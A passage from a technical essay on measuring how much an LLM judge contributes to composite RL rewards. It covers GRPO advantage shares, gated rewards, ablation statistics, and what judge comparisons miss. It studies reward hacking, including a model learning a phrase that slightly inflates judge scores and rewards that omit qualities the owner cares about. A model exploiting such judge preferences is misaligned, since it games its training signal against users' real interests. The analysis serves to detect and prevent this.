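In the earlier group with $V = (1,1,0,0)$ and judge scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80, the judge's share of the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is 2%. When all four rollouts pass, it is 100%. GRPO gives both groups the same spread of advantages, so if 40% of the groups in a batch are unanimous and the rest look like the mixed one, the judge determines about 41% of the batch's advantage. This can't be seen from the judge's average score or its weight. The share can also be negative, which means the judge's scores worked against the rest of the reward.

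A gate needs a different split. If the judge gives every passing rollout 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the formula, with $VJ$ in place of $J$, assigns the judge 29% of the advantage, although its scores distinguish nothing. Subtracting $m$, the judge's average among the group's passing rollouts, fixes this:

$$R = V(1 + \lambda m) + \lambda V (J - m)$$

The two terms are uncorrelated, and only the second depends on differences between the judge's scores, so the second term's share of the variance is the judge's share. Tan and colleagues reported a cruder measure, the fraction of training in which the judge's score was active. Even this measure rose, showing that the judge mattered more as the model improved. A large share can be good or bad. Gwak and Ritter's control, which shuffles the extra scores, can help tell which, but it requires another training run.

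**Training with each component alone.** This is the only one of the four tests that measures what the model learned, but its results are noisy. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of $s$, an estimate of $I$ from single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}\,s$, because it combines three trained models. Tam and colleagues' final system varied by 2.2 points on unfamiliar puzzles just from re-evaluating it with different random seeds. If $s$ is 2.2, the estimate of $I$ has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, as large as any of the interactions in Peng and colleagues' results. Detecting an interaction of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 13 repeats of each condition, or 39 training runs. Detecting one of 10 points would take about two repeats of each.

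Many researchers save money by removing only one component at a time. This shows what a component adds to the mixture, but not whether it would have the same effect alone. When Tam and colleagues removed the judge, their model's score fell by 10.5 points on unfamiliar puzzles and 4.0 on familiar ones. They didn't train a model with the judge alone, so we cannot compute the interaction from these results.

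A gate makes removals even harder to interpret. In Ye and colleagues' reward, the length rule acts only on the judge's language score, so removing that score also removed the rule, and the average caption length rose from 203 to 375. When they removed only the rule, the length fell from 203 to 81. The language score alone therefore shortened captions by an average of 294, and adding the rule lengthened them by 122. A developer who removed only the language score would see just the net difference of 172.

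### What the tests cannot reveal

Comparing judges cannot reveal a preference that they all share. Suppose the training judge's score is $q + b + e_1$ and the reference judge's is $q + b + e_2$, where $q$ is quality, $b$ is a shared preference for some feature, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the judges' separate errors. The difference is $e_1 - e_2$, so $b$ cancels however large it is. The exploitation rate also misses shared preferences, because it counts only criteria that the reference judges reject. Replacing the judge during training reveals only preferences that the old and new judges don't share. When Tam and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge its own tools, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.9% on unfamiliar puzzles and fell from 28.7% to 16.3% on questions about images. The choice of judge clearly mattered, but a preference common to both judges could have affected both results.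 Human ratings, or tests of whether the output helps someone, can expose such a preference if the raters don't share it.

Qualities that no component measures do not show up in the scores. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no plan that scores higher is ever worse for the owner. If it covers only the attic, cleaning just that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, though the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. In this example, an omission is harmless only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room the reward covers. A rubric with ten criteria can easily omit qualities that together matter more than one of its criteria.

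An evaluation can leave out the same quality as the reward. When Ye and colleagues removed the language score, results in pairwise comparisons fell from −12.0 to −51.0. But the score for correctness and completeness rose from 52.0 to 53.4, and a benchmark of how useful captions are for answering questions rose from 75.0 to 76.3. Those two measures alone would have suggested that the language judge was a hindrance.

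Effects smaller than the judge's noise are hard to find in its scores, but they can still change the model. Suppose repeated gradings of the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and some phrase adds 0.01. A response with the phrase then outscores an equally good one without it about 53% of the time. In groups where the code check gives every rollout the same result, normalisation makes the judge's score differences as large as the reward differences in other groups. Over many thousands of comparisons, the small advantage pushes the model toward using the phrase.

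Such an effect may therefore appear in the model's outputs before it appears in the judge's scores. Comparing early and late responses, as the CHERRL detectors did, can reveal a phrase that has become common for unknown reasons. Finding out whether training with the judge alone would have made the phrase common still takes a separate run.
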